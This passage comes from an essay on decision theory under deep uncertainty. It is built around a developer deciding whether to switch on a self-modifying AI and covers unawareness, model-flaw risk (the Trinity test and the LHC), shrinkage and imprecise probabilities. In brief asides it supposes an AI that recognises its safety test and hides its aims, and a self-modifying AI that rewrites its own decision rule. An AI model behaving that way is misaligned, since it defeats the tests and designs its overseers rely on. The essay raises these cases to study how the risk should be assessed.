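The developer has so far sorted the future into success and catastrophe. She may have left something out, such as a system that works well for years while people gradually lose the ability to manage without it. Or she may have listed every possibility but misjudged how likely they are. Bayes' rule won't reveal either fault, since it only shifts credence among the possibilities she starts with.

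### Small and large worlds

Leonard Savage, whose axioms provide the best-known case for acting on credences, was aware of the first problem. Taken literally, his theory treats a person's whole life as one decision, in which she chooses a plan for every situation that might arise. He compared this to the proverb "look before you leap", and the opposite approach to "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". His son Sam quotes him in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (Savage 2020) as writing that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan even a picnic or a game of chess on the "look before you leap" principle.

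People can instead apply the theory to a small world, a simplified version of the decision in which they can list every relevant possibility in advance. Savage's example is a man finishing an omelette, with five good eggs in the bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away. If he also doesn't know whether one rotten egg would ruin the omelette, he can list four possibilities instead of two. He can expand the list in the same way for any other doubt that occurs to him.

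Savage called it ridiculous to plan an entire life in detail, though he is sometimes quoted as having said this about using his theory outside small worlds. He recommended cutting big problems down to small worlds, but admitted he couldn't give precise rules for doing so. He also noticed that the outcomes in a small world are less definite than they look. If a man wins a convertible, for example, what follows still depends on whether he falls ill and whether he gets his holiday in the sun. The developer's +1 for success is likewise an average over many futures, most of which she has never considered.

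In *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007), the economist Ken Binmore says he thinks Bayesian decision theory is valid only in small worlds. He calls a world large if some of its problems can't be dealt with until they arise. Elsewhere he compares the theory to Euclid's geometry, which works for a triangle in a field but fails for one drawn across a continent.

His argument depends on where priors come from. As he reads Savage, a person starts with gut feelings and asks what she would believe after each course of events she can foresee. Her answers will probably be inconsistent, so she adjusts them until they fit together, and her prior summarises the adjusted answers. Bayes' rule then merely saves her from memorising them. If something happens that she never considered, she has no prepared answer, and she has reason to distrust her other answers because she worked them out without considering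 it.

Switching on a self-modifying AI looks like a large-world decision, because nobody can list in advance the strategies of a system more capable than its designers. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, use the same distinction to criticise studies of how far people should trust AI advisers. They point out that once somebody has laid out the possibilities, the choice is nearly trivial. This is true of the developer, who only has to calculate 1 − 100p.

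But almost every real decision, including buying a house, belongs to a large world, and people still have to make it. Sam Savage compares small-world models to paper aeroplanes, which can't carry passengers but do teach people about flight. The comparison is fair, though aircraft designers could also test many intermediate models and learn from the crashes.

### Something she hasn't thought of

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the MIRI research agenda described earlier, thinks that a Bayesian can handle unforeseen possibilities without any special kind of uncertainty. A reasoner with limited time and imagination knows that her list of possibilities is incomplete, so she can reserve some credence for "something I haven't thought of" and value actions that would add to the list.

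He considers the chance of a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 70 years. Nobody can foresee all the developments that might matter, but a forecaster can ask whether the average surprise would make a cure more likely, and adjust her credence if it would. If she has no idea whether surprises will make a cure more or less likely, she can stay at 50% and expect her credence to change a lot later. When she has to act, she uses her best estimate at the time.

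This works less well for credences near zero. A credence of 0.5% can hardly fall, unlike one of 50%, which can move equally far in either direction. The developer's present credence must also be consistent with how she thinks future discoveries might change it, as in the earlier example of the sceptic and the cyberattack. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that some discovery would raise her credence in catastrophe to 20%, she can't consistently put the risk at 0.5% now.

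A catch-all possibility also needs a utility. Suppose she gives 0.5% to the catastrophes she has thought of, 5% to "something else" and 94.5% to success. If u is the average utility of "something else", then

EU(switch on) = 0.945 − 99 × 0.005 + 0.05u = 0.45 + 0.05u

To get a value for u, suppose some of these surprises are as bad as catastrophe and the rest are as good as success.

| Share of surprises that are catastrophic | Average utility of a surprise | Expected utility of switching on |
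|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1 | +0.5 |
| 1% | 0 | +0.45 |
| 10% | −9 | 0 |
| 20% | −19 | −0.5 |
| 50% | −49 | −2 |

She should switch the AI on if fewer than one surprise in ten is catastrophic, but it is hard to see how she could know whether that is true. Setting u to 0 amounts to claiming that exactly 1% of surprises are catastrophic, so it is less neutral than it seems. If she instead assumes that surprises are as good on average as the outcomes she has listed, the catch-all can never change her decision. Some surprises could also be far better than success, and waiting has unforeseen consequences too.

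Soares's reply therefore shows that a Bayesian can represent unawareness, which Binmore's argument might lead people to doubt. The reply doesn't show what numbers she should use.

His advice to value new possibilities is more useful. In the 20% row, the total risk is 1.5%, so the developer would wait. Suppose she could first run a free search that would expose 60% of the catastrophic surprises, and she would cancel the launch if it exposed one. If it found nothing, the remaining risk would be about 0.9%, and she would switch the AI on. Searching first has an expected utility of about +0.09, compared with 0 for waiting.

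She may even be able to estimate how many failures she is missing. Suppose two teams search separately for ways the system could fail. Each finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. Since the second team found half of the failures on the first team's list, it probably found about half of all failures, which suggests a total of 40. The teams have found 30 different ones, so about 10 remain. This assumes that the teams think independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. Both assumptions are doubtful for engineers with the same training, and if they are wrong, the estimate will usually be too low.

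Such methods fit a puzzle that Steele and Stefánsson (2021) discuss in *Beyond Uncertainty*. People can't foresee what they will become aware of, yet they apparently learn to recognise when they are likely to have missed something. A developer in a new field should reserve more credence for surprises than an insurer of wooden houses, even though neither can say what those surprises would be.

### When a new possibility turns up

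Suppose the developer gave a credence of 99.5% to success and 0.5% to catastrophe, leaving none for other possibilities. A colleague then describes a third possibility. Ordinary updating can't raise its credence above zero, because it only multiplies existing credences, and this one starts at zero.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism for someone who discovers a new possibility. Under this rule, she gives it some credence and shrinks her old credences in proportion, so that their ratios stay the same. If the new possibility gets 10%, success falls from 99.5% to 89.55% and catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.45%, so success is still 199 times as likely as catastrophe. The rule doesn't determine how much credence the new possibility should get. A Bayesian who had reserved credence for "something else" could take the 10% from that reserve and leave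 her other credences unchanged.

Steele and Stefánsson have argued that rationality doesn't always require people to preserve the old ratios. Suppose the colleague points out that the system might recognise its safety test, a possibility that had never occurred to her. The launch would still end in success or catastrophe, so this doesn't add a third outcome. She now thinks there is a 20% chance that the system can recognise the test, and that the risk of catastrophe is 4% if it can and still 0.5% if it can't. Her overall credence in catastrophe should rise to 1.2%, and she should wait. If she had kept the ratio of success to catastrophe at 199 to 1, she would have launched.

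A defender of the rule could say that she learned both a new idea and some evidence about the system from her colleague, and that the rule applies only to the idea. That may rescue the rule, but it makes it less useful, because people rarely get an idea without some reason to take it seriously.

### When the argument may be flawed

A complete list of possibilities is no protection against a bad calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that experts who calculate a risk are really giving the risk on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

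P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose experts calculate that the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion. Their argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the total risk, a thousand times the experts' own figure. If the catastrophe did happen, their argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

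One in a thousand is a modest allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

An error can be in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Rechecking the arithmetic would have saved the spacecraft but wouldn't have corrected Kelvin's estimate.

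Suppose the developer's engineers put the risk of catastrophe from switching on their AI at 0.1%. The developer thinks there is a 5% chance that their argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 20%. Her credence in catastrophe should be about 1.1%, so she should wait. If the engineers refined their argument until it put the risk at one in a billion, her credence should still be just above 1%.

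She would gain much more from a second argument. If it also has a 5% chance of being flawed, independently of the first, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.25%, and the total risk drops to about 0.15%. But if both arguments assume that the system can't recognise a test, they could easily fail together.

People who are almost certain of disaster should also allow for flaws in their arguments. Suppose an argument implies a 99% risk, but has a 50% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The total risk is then 50%. But to get below the 1% threshold, the developer has to be about 99% sure that the argument fails, even if she sees no other danger. A plausible objection to Goertzel's "Scary Idea" is therefore not nearly enough to show that she should launch.

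The weak point of the formula is P(X | not A). A bad argument for safety doesn't make a system dangerous, just as a bad proof doesn't make a theorem false. To estimate this probability, the developer has to ask how worried she would be if she had never seen the argument, so she is back to relying on her prior.

### The Trinity test

People have faced something like the switch-on decision before. In 1942, while planning the first atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn up the atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that it could not. The Manhattan Project exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945.

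In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million. By her account, the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe later denied that there had ever been such a probability, because the reaction was impossible. If Compton did set that limit and was maximising expected utility, he thought catastrophe was about 330,000 times as bad as success was good.

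Bethe's answer gives P(X | A), which he took to be zero. If his argument had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk of X given a flaw was also one in a thousand, the total risk was one in a million and Compton could proceed. If the chance of a flaw was one in a hundred, the total was one in 100,000 and he should have stopped. Nobody knows which figure was right for physicists working in a new field during a war. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb in 1954 expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Ord and colleagues use this test as an example of a bad model in a hard science, in a case where everyone knew the stakes were high.

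Trinity resembles the AI decision in that a few people took an irreversible risk for everyone else, were competing with a rival, and learned of the danger only because one of them happened to think of it. But once Teller had described the danger, the physicists had a definite question to answer. The reaction could spread only if it produced energy faster than the hot gas lost it, and they could calculate both rates. The developer has no equation for whether her system's aims are good, and the system, unlike a bomb, can redesign itself after she has assessed it.

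### The Large Hadron Collider

Before CERN started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, critics worried that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a form of "strange matter" that would convert everything it touched into more strange matter. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused collisions at even higher energies for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

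Physicists had made a similar argument for an earlier American collider and put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in that argument. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error, which is far higher than the calculated risk.

In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be left to observe its destruction. They repaired the argument with evidence about when planets formed, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The original argument was flawed but its conclusion was probably right, so P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, can be very small.

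The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several arguments that the new collider was safe, each of which matters only if the earlier ones are wrong. Any black holes it made should evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have been trapped in the Earth long ago. If that argument also fails, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

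Ord and colleagues admired this work but didn't think it should settle the question. Suppose people would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the risk of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%, and they saw no argument for a figure that low.

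*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It objects that the chance of an error in such a number is far greater than the number itself. Even in simple arithmetic, the chance of a mistake is higher than that.

Taken too far, this reasoning would mean that nobody should drop a pencil, since nobody can prove, with no chance of error, that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, and that holding on to it seems just as likely to destroy it. The collider was a harder case because physicists had described specific mechanisms, however improbable, by which it could cause a disaster, and people have described mechanisms for AI too.

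The main difference is that collisions like the collider's had already happened many times in nature over billions of years, while there is no comparable record for switching on self-modifying AIs. The probabilities of disaster in the AI decision are also much larger. Allowing for error can multiply a calculated risk of one in a billion by a thousand, but someone who already puts the risk of an AI at 10% hardly needs the formula to decide to wait.

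### Shrinking shaky estimates

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, started from a different mistake, which is to take a rough estimate of an action's value literally. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly prefer the second.

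The website BeerAdvocate handled this problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. The same method would score the first restaurant at about 3.97 and the second at about 4.70. The Beta priors used earlier to estimate failure rates work the same way.

For estimates that don't come with a number of reviews, Karnofsky used normal distributions, or bell curves. Let the prior for an action's value have mean m and standard deviation s, and let somebody produce an estimate x whose error has standard deviation e. Then

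adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

This is an average of the prior and the estimate, weighted toward the more precise one. If m is 0, s is 1 and the error is as large as the estimate itself, the adjusted value is x/(x² + 1). An estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and an estimate of 1,000 to about 0.001, so Pascal's mugger lowers the value of his offer by promising more.

Shrinkage also protects people who choose among many options. Suppose a company has ten AI designs, each with a true risk of 2%, and each estimate of that risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 3.5%. The estimates are right on average, but the company will pick a design with the lowest estimate, which is almost certain to be 0.5%, and launch it when it should not have. Writers on charity call this the optimizer's curse, and Coverage Critic (2019), a blog, discusses Karnofsky's adjustment as a proposed solution.

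Some readers took Karnofsky to be attacking expected value. Toby Ord replied in the comments that calculating expected value badly is different from maximising it. Ord was right about the formula, which follows from Bayes' rule. But Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, thought Karnofsky was making a broader practical point. Even if maximising expected value is the right goal, writing down the probabilities and payoffs may be a poor way to pursue it, because people easily get them wrong.

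Ord and Karnofsky also disagreed about small probabilities. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) objects that people turn confusion into great confidence when they feel too unsure to assign a probability below one in a million, multiply that by 10⁵⁰ lives, and conclude that a charity must be wonderful. Ord replied to the earlier post that bell curves don't suit every problem, because their tails are so thin that they practically rule out extreme outcomes. With a different prior, an extreme claim might deserve much more weight.

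This matters for the switch-on example, where the value of launching can't be more than +1 but can be as low as −99. A bell curve centred on +0.5 with a standard deviation of 2 puts about 40% of its probability on impossible values above +1. The formula is therefore only a rough guide here, but it still shows how much depends on the prior. Suppose the engineers estimate the value of launching at +0.5, and the developer's prior has a standard deviation of 1.

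| Mean of the prior | Adjusted value, careful estimate (e = 0.5) | Adjusted value, rough estimate (e = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| −1 | +0.2 | −0.7 |

If her prior has a mean of 0, the value of waiting, shrinkage can never change her decision, because it makes a positive estimate smaller but doesn't bring it to 0. A positive but rough estimate should stop her only if she already thought launches of this kind were worse than waiting on average.

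Karnofsky accepts that there is no agreed way to choose the prior, since a deworming charity, like an AI launch, belongs to several reference classes. He prefers to rely on intuition, which he thinks draws on more information than he could write down. Intuition makes him sceptical of estimates of a charity's value because the more closely GiveWell examined one, the more unwarranted optimism it usually found, but nobody has had that kind of experience with self-modifying AI.

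## Should ignorance be expressed as a range of probabilities?

Every method the developer has tried needs a prior, and she can't find one she trusts. She might decide that she doesn't know enough to give a single number, and say only that p, the probability that launching leads to catastrophe, is between 0.1% and 10%. The expected utility of launching then ranges from +0.9 when p is 0.1% to −9 when p is 10%, so she needs a different rule for choosing.

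### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known case for ranges comes from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one marble, and you can bet on its colour for a fixed prize.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | blue | between 0 and 2/3 |
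| III | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II, and bet IV to bet III. Somebody who maximises expected utility and prefers I to II must think that red is more probable than black. If she also prefers IV to III, she must think that black or yellow is more probable than red or yellow, so black is more probable than red. No probabilities satisfy both conditions. The choices also break Savage's sure-thing principle, because yellow gives the same result in I and II, and the same result in III and IV.

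The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes this pattern as a robust experimental finding, though some researchers, including Binmore, have found it rarer than usually assumed. It also mentions an explanation from Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that needs only ordinary probabilities. People who offer bets often know something that we don't. If you suspect that the experimenter will leave out the blue marbles when you choose II and the yellow ones when you choose III, you should choose I and IV. The developer has good reason for this sort of suspicion if her system can recognise a test and hide its aims, but little reason otherwise.

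### A set of probabilities is different from an average

People who think Ellsberg's choices are reasonable even when the chooser has no suspicions usually represent a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities, an approach called imprecise probability. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* (2014), names Isaac Levi and Peter Walley among its supporters. We can picture the set as a committee whose members each assign precise probabilities. In Ellsberg's case, every member gives red a probability of 1/3, but their probabilities for blue range from 0 to 2/3.

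A range can arise even when someone starts from precise judgements. Suppose the developer's system has two safeguards, each with a 5% chance of failing, and a catastrophe happens only if both fail. If the safeguards fail independently, the risk is 0.25%. If they always fail together, it is 5%, and if they never do, it is zero. If she knows nothing about how the failures are related, she can conclude only that the risk is between 0 and 5%.

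A Bayesian might suggest that she put a probability distribution over the possible values of p. If she thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be the right figure, her credence in catastrophe is the mean, 5.05%, and launching has an expected utility of −4.05. But expected utility depends only on that mean, so her decision is the same as if she were certain the risk was 5.05%. The same method can't produce Ellsberg's choices, because someone who treats every mixture of blue and yellow as equally likely has a mean of 1/3 for blue and should be indifferent between I and II.

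With a set of probabilities, the developer doesn't claim that any value in the range is more or less likely than another. She also has no preference between launching and waiting, but she doesn't find them equally good. If she used the single probability p = 1%, she would be exactly indifferent, and raising the value of success from 1 to 1.1 would make her launch. With the range from 0.1% to 10%, the same increase doesn't give her a preference, because launching is still better at one end and worse at the other. Her preferences therefore violate the completeness axiom.

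Weirich points out in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that reflection can't make up for missing information, so a decision-maker's probability may stay imprecise until new evidence arrives.

### What should she do with the range?

Launching is better if every value in the range is below 1%, and waiting is better if every value is above 1%. Rules for choosing with a set of probabilities can lead to different choices only if the range includes values on both sides of 1%. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares several such rules, including maxmin, maximax and E-admissibility.

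| Rule | How it works | Result for p between 0.1% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | Choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest | Wait (0 against −9) |
| Maximax | Choose the option whose highest expected utility is highest | Switch on (+0.9 against 0) |
| Hurwicz rule | Average the lowest and highest expected utility, using a chosen weight for each | Switch on only if the lowest gets a weight below 1/11 |
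| Minimax regret | Choose the option that could fall least far short of the best one | Wait (0.9 against 9) |
| Bewley's rule | Keep to the status quo unless another option is better on every probability | Leave the AI off |
| E-admissibility | Permit any option that is best on at least one probability | Either |

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for maxmin expected utility. People often confuse it with the cruder maximin rule, which ignores probabilities and compares only the worst outcomes. Under maximin, the developer compares −99 with 0 and waits even if the risk is one in a trillion. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* describes maximin as tempting when nobody can assign probabilities, and mentions AI as a possible case. Maxmin expected utility is less extreme, because under it the developer launches if the top of her range is below 1%.

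In the Hurwicz rule, the weight on the worst case expresses how pessimistic the chooser wants to be. If the weight is w, launching has a value of −9w + 0.9(1 − w), which is positive only if w is below 1/11. Similarly, a Bayesian who believes p is either 0.1% or 10% launches only if her credence in 10% is below 1/11. The calculations match here because 10% is the bad end of the range for launching and waiting is always worth 0. They differ in Ellsberg's urn, where the worst case for a bet on blue is the best case for a bet on yellow, and a pessimist can dislike both bets.

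An option's regret is how much less it is worth than the best available option. If the developer launches and the right probability of catastrophe was 10%, her regret is 9. If she waits and it was 0.1%, her regret is 0.9. This argument for waiting is intuitive, but it depends on what other options she has. For example, she might also be able to launch the system at full power, with success worth +20 and ten times the risk of catastrophe.

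| Option | Expected utility at p = 0.1% | Expected utility at p = 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 18.8 |
| Ordinary launch | +0.9 | −9 | 17.9 |
| Full-power launch | +18.8 | −99 | 99 |

Under this rule, she would never choose the full-power launch, because it makes catastrophe certain at the top of the range. Yet adding it to her list of options changes her choice from waiting to an ordinary launch. It is hard to see why a reckless plan she rejects should make a slightly less reckless one acceptable.

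The economist Truman Bewley's rule depends on the status quo instead. If the AI is off, the developer leaves it off. With the same beliefs, she leaves it running if a colleague has already switched it on and switching it off would return her to the value of waiting, because running it is better than waiting at 0.1%. Entrepreneurs face a milder version of this problem. Gans (2025), in *Knightian Uncertainty and Bayesian Entrepreneurship*, finds that the main Bayesian predictions about experiments, financing and strategy still hold when entrepreneurs' preferences are incomplete in the way Bewley described.

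Levi's rule is E-admissibility, while Walley favoured a more permissive one, maximality, which rules out an option only if some single alternative is better at every probability in the range. The two rules can differ once the developer has a third option. Suppose a limited launch has half the danger and 40% of the benefit of a full launch, so its expected utility is about 0.4 − 50p. Maximality permits it because it is better than waiting if p is 0.1% and better than a full launch if p is 10%. E-admissibility excludes it because it isn't the best option at any value of p. The full launch is better than the limited one when p is below about 0.8%, and waiting is better than the limited one when p is above that.

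Both rules permit the developer either to launch or to wait, so they don't answer her original question. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* that this problem extends far beyond AI, because maximality, when applied to the indirect effects of our actions, conflicts with many of the rankings that effective altruists have proposed for doing good. A defender can answer that a rule should leave a choice open when the evidence does, and that the developer can settle it on other grounds, such as whether the public has agreed to the risk. That is reasonable for somebody choosing between charities, but the developer wanted the theory to tell her whether the danger of launching was acceptable.

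### Learning from a test

The usual way to update a set of probabilities is to apply Bayes' rule to every member. In the first safety test described earlier, 95% of safe systems and 40% of dangerous ones would pass. If the developer's system passes, her range moves from 0.1–10% to about 0.04–4.5%. The rules still give different answers, but after three independent passes the top of the range is about 0.8%, and she can launch under all of them. If the system instead fails the first test, the range moves to about 1.2–57%, and she should wait under all of them. She can therefore use a range to work out how much more testing she needs, provided the tests are independent.

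This fails if she starts from complete ignorance and lets p be anywhere from 0 to 100%. When the test is less than perfect, Bayes' rule can't move a probability of exactly 0 or 100%, and the updated values between them still cover everything in between, so her range is still 0 to 100% after any number of passes. Walley accepted this result. He considered such a range a trivial model that nobody should expect to be useful, but thought slightly narrower ranges could still lead to reasonable conclusions. The developer therefore has to exclude some extreme values before she sees any evidence, which takes the kind of judgement she was trying to avoid.

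Evidence can also widen a range, an effect called dilation. Suppose she has a precise credence of 0.8% in catastrophe, so she would launch. She is then offered a free test with a device that is never wrong, except that its green and red lights may have been wired the wrong way round. She has no idea how likely this is, so her range for it is 0 to 100%. A green light means the system is certainly safe if the wiring is right and certainly dangerous if it is reversed, so her range for catastrophe becomes 0 to 100%. A red light has the same effect. Under maxmin she will wait whichever light comes on, so the test can only stop her from launching, and she would pay to avoid it.

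The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar coin example by the philosopher Roger White and defends the widening. The green light is excellent news to someone who is sure the wiring is right, but terrible news to someone who is sure it is reversed. The developer takes both views seriously, so the light should leave her less settled. But the widening can still do harm. Even if she puts the chance of reversed wiring between 40% and 60%, either light widens her 0.8% to a range from about 0.5% to 1.2%, and under maxmin she waits. Like Buchak's theory, maxmin can give people a reason to refuse free information about safety.

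### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argued that people with imprecise credences can pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone offers you two bets, one after the other, on a single toss of a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails. The second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. If your probability for heads ranges from 0 to 1, the expected value of each bet ranges from −10 to +15, so under maxmin you refuse both and get nothing. A person with a precise probability would accept at least one, because the two expected values add up to 5 whatever that probability is.

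If you know that both bets are coming, you can avoid refusing both by comparing whole plans, since accepting both guarantees 5 and refusing both guarantees 0. Elga objects that you care only about the total amount and don't mind risk, so he sees no reason why your decision about the second bet should depend on whether you took the first. But if you use maxmin, you have a good reason, because the second bet insures the first by removing the dependence on an unknown bias, which was the only thing you disliked.

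Elga originally claimed that no rule for imprecise probabilities forbids refusing both bets. Chandler found one that does, as did Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, and Elga acknowledged this in a correction. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied that this rule has strange consequences in other decisions, and that a rule may reasonably permit refusing both bets as long as it doesn't require refusing them. Elga's example therefore counts more against applying maxmin to one bet at a time than against expressing ignorance as a range of probabilities.

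A harder problem is that people who follow maxmin can change their minds in ways they foresee and dislike. Suppose you prefer bet IV on Ellsberg's urn, which wins on blue or yellow, to bet III, which wins on red or yellow. Somebody draws a marble, tells you whether it is yellow, and lets you swap bets. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the probability of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of blue is between 0 and 2/3, so under maxmin you swap IV for III. You therefore get the same results as bet III, although before the draw you preferred IV and knew this would happen.

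Anyone who can commit to a plan can avoid this. But a self-modifying AI that followed maxmin would have a reason to rewrite itself before the draw, much like the agent that faced the perfect predictor. Its designers could not assume that it would keep using the rule they gave it.

### Soares against maxmin

Nate Soares took up the subject after meeting someone who refused to assign some probabilities and followed maxmin instead. In *Knightian uncertainty*, the last of a series of posts, he argues that maxmin doesn't even provide the caution that attracts people to it. He imagines two boxes, each with drawers A and B. You face one box without knowing which, and must choose a drawer.

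| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,300 (average +$3) | gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,500 (average +$5) | gain $10 |

Under maxmin you choose drawer A, because its lowest expected value is $3 and drawer B's is $2. You then lose $1,000 almost every time. Maxmin makes you cautious about which box you face, but you still treat the known chances inside the box exactly as you would under expected utility. The developer's choices would be just as surprising. She would launch her system if thousands of trials had established that its risk was 0.9%, but she would wait if her range were 0.1% to 1.1%, although most of that range is below 0.9%.

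Soares's example is a little unfair because its prizes are in dollars. If the amounts were utilities, which already include how much a person minds losing, it would be much less obvious that drawer B is better. Soares makes the same point against Elga-style choices. He would refuse to pay $1,000,000 to get $2,000,001 if a coin lands heads, refuse the same bet on tails, and gladly take the two together. Losing a million dollars would hurt him far more than gaining a million would help, which explains his choices without a range of probabilities.

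Soares concludes from this that caution belongs in the utilities. A developer who wants to be more careful should value catastrophe at −999 instead of −99, which lowers her threshold to 0.1%. But this makes her more careful about every risk, including a 0.5% risk established by thousands of trials. Someone who shares Ellsberg's preferences wants to accept that risk but refuse one whose probability is unknown, and no value for catastrophe will give her both results. Soares would say that she is wrong to want both, but his argument about utilities doesn't show this.

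Another of his examples is a tennis match that has already been played. You know that one player was far better than the other, but not which one, so you think the probability that a given player won is either 0 or 1. A bookmaker offers you odds of a billion to one on whichever player you choose. Under maxmin, you refuse, since you might pick the loser. You could toss a fair coin to choose the player, which gives you an even chance of winning whoever won the match. But once the coin has landed, you again face a bet on a particular player, and if you reapply maxmin, you refuse it.

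Soares argues that he would end up richer than somebody who uses maxmin. When an opponent is choosing against him, he can play as defensively as a maxmin user would, and when nobody is, he can accept good bets that a maxmin user would turn down. This is a strong argument about betting games, where winnings can be compared after many rounds. It is much weaker for switching on the AI, because nobody will make that decision often enough to allow such a comparison. Soares also accepts that maxmin may be a useful habit for people, who tend to be overconfident and rarely imagine how badly things could go.

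### Why these two numbers?

The developer gave up a precise value for p because she couldn't defend one, but her range has two precise ends. This is especially awkward under maxmin, because only the top of the range affects her decision. She launches if the top is 0.9% and waits if it is 1.1%. If she can't say whether p is 0.9% or 1.1%, she can hardly be sure which of those is the highest reasonable value. She also can't include everything that is possible, because, as Soares points out, there is always some chance that we have been misled about reality and something dreadful is about to happen.

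She could use a set of possible ranges, but then she would need to defend the limits of that set, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating this as a practical matter. A model of belief should be as complicated as the problem requires, just as someone predicting the tides has to include the Moon but can leave out Venus. On this view, 0.1% and 10% are rough limits that represent a vague state of mind. This is a fair defence of using a range to describe what she believes, but it doesn't help much when her decision depends on the exact value of either limit.

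Defenders of ranges answer that a precise best guess is at least as arbitrary. Suppose the developer wants to be neutral across the range from 0.1% to 10%, which can also be written as one in 1,000 to one in 10. Her credence depends on whether she is neutral between the percentages or between the values of N in "one in N".

| What she treats as equally likely | Her credence in catastrophe | Expected utility of switching on |
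|---|---|---|
| Every percentage from 0.1% to 10% | 5.05% | −4.05 |
| Equal ratios, so that 0.1–1% is as likely as 1–10% | about 2.1% | −1.15 |
| Every value of n from 10 to 1,000, where the risk is one in n | about 0.5% | +0.53 |

She waits in the first two cases and launches in the third, although she only described the same ignorance in different ways. Chandler argues more generally that someone who suspends judgement about a quantity should also suspend judgement about 1 divided by that quantity, and that no single probability distribution treats equal intervals of both as equally likely. Climate scientists face this problem with ice in clouds, because how long the ice stays in a cloud and how fast it falls describe the same process and are inversely related. A set containing every distribution avoids this problem.

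*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* replies that this argument confuses how a person should settle on a credence with which credence her evidence best supports. Her evidence might support a precise credence even if nobody has a reliable way to find it. This shows that a range isn't compulsory. But the developer has to act on a number she can find, and a correct credence that nobody can identify guides her no better than a range does.

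A range at least shows her how much the probability depends on the choice of method. If somebody reports only the 0.5% in the last row, readers can't tell that an equally neutral method would have given a probability ten times as high. A range is therefore useful even to a Bayesian who intends to average over it and maximise expected utility.

### Building ignorance into an AI

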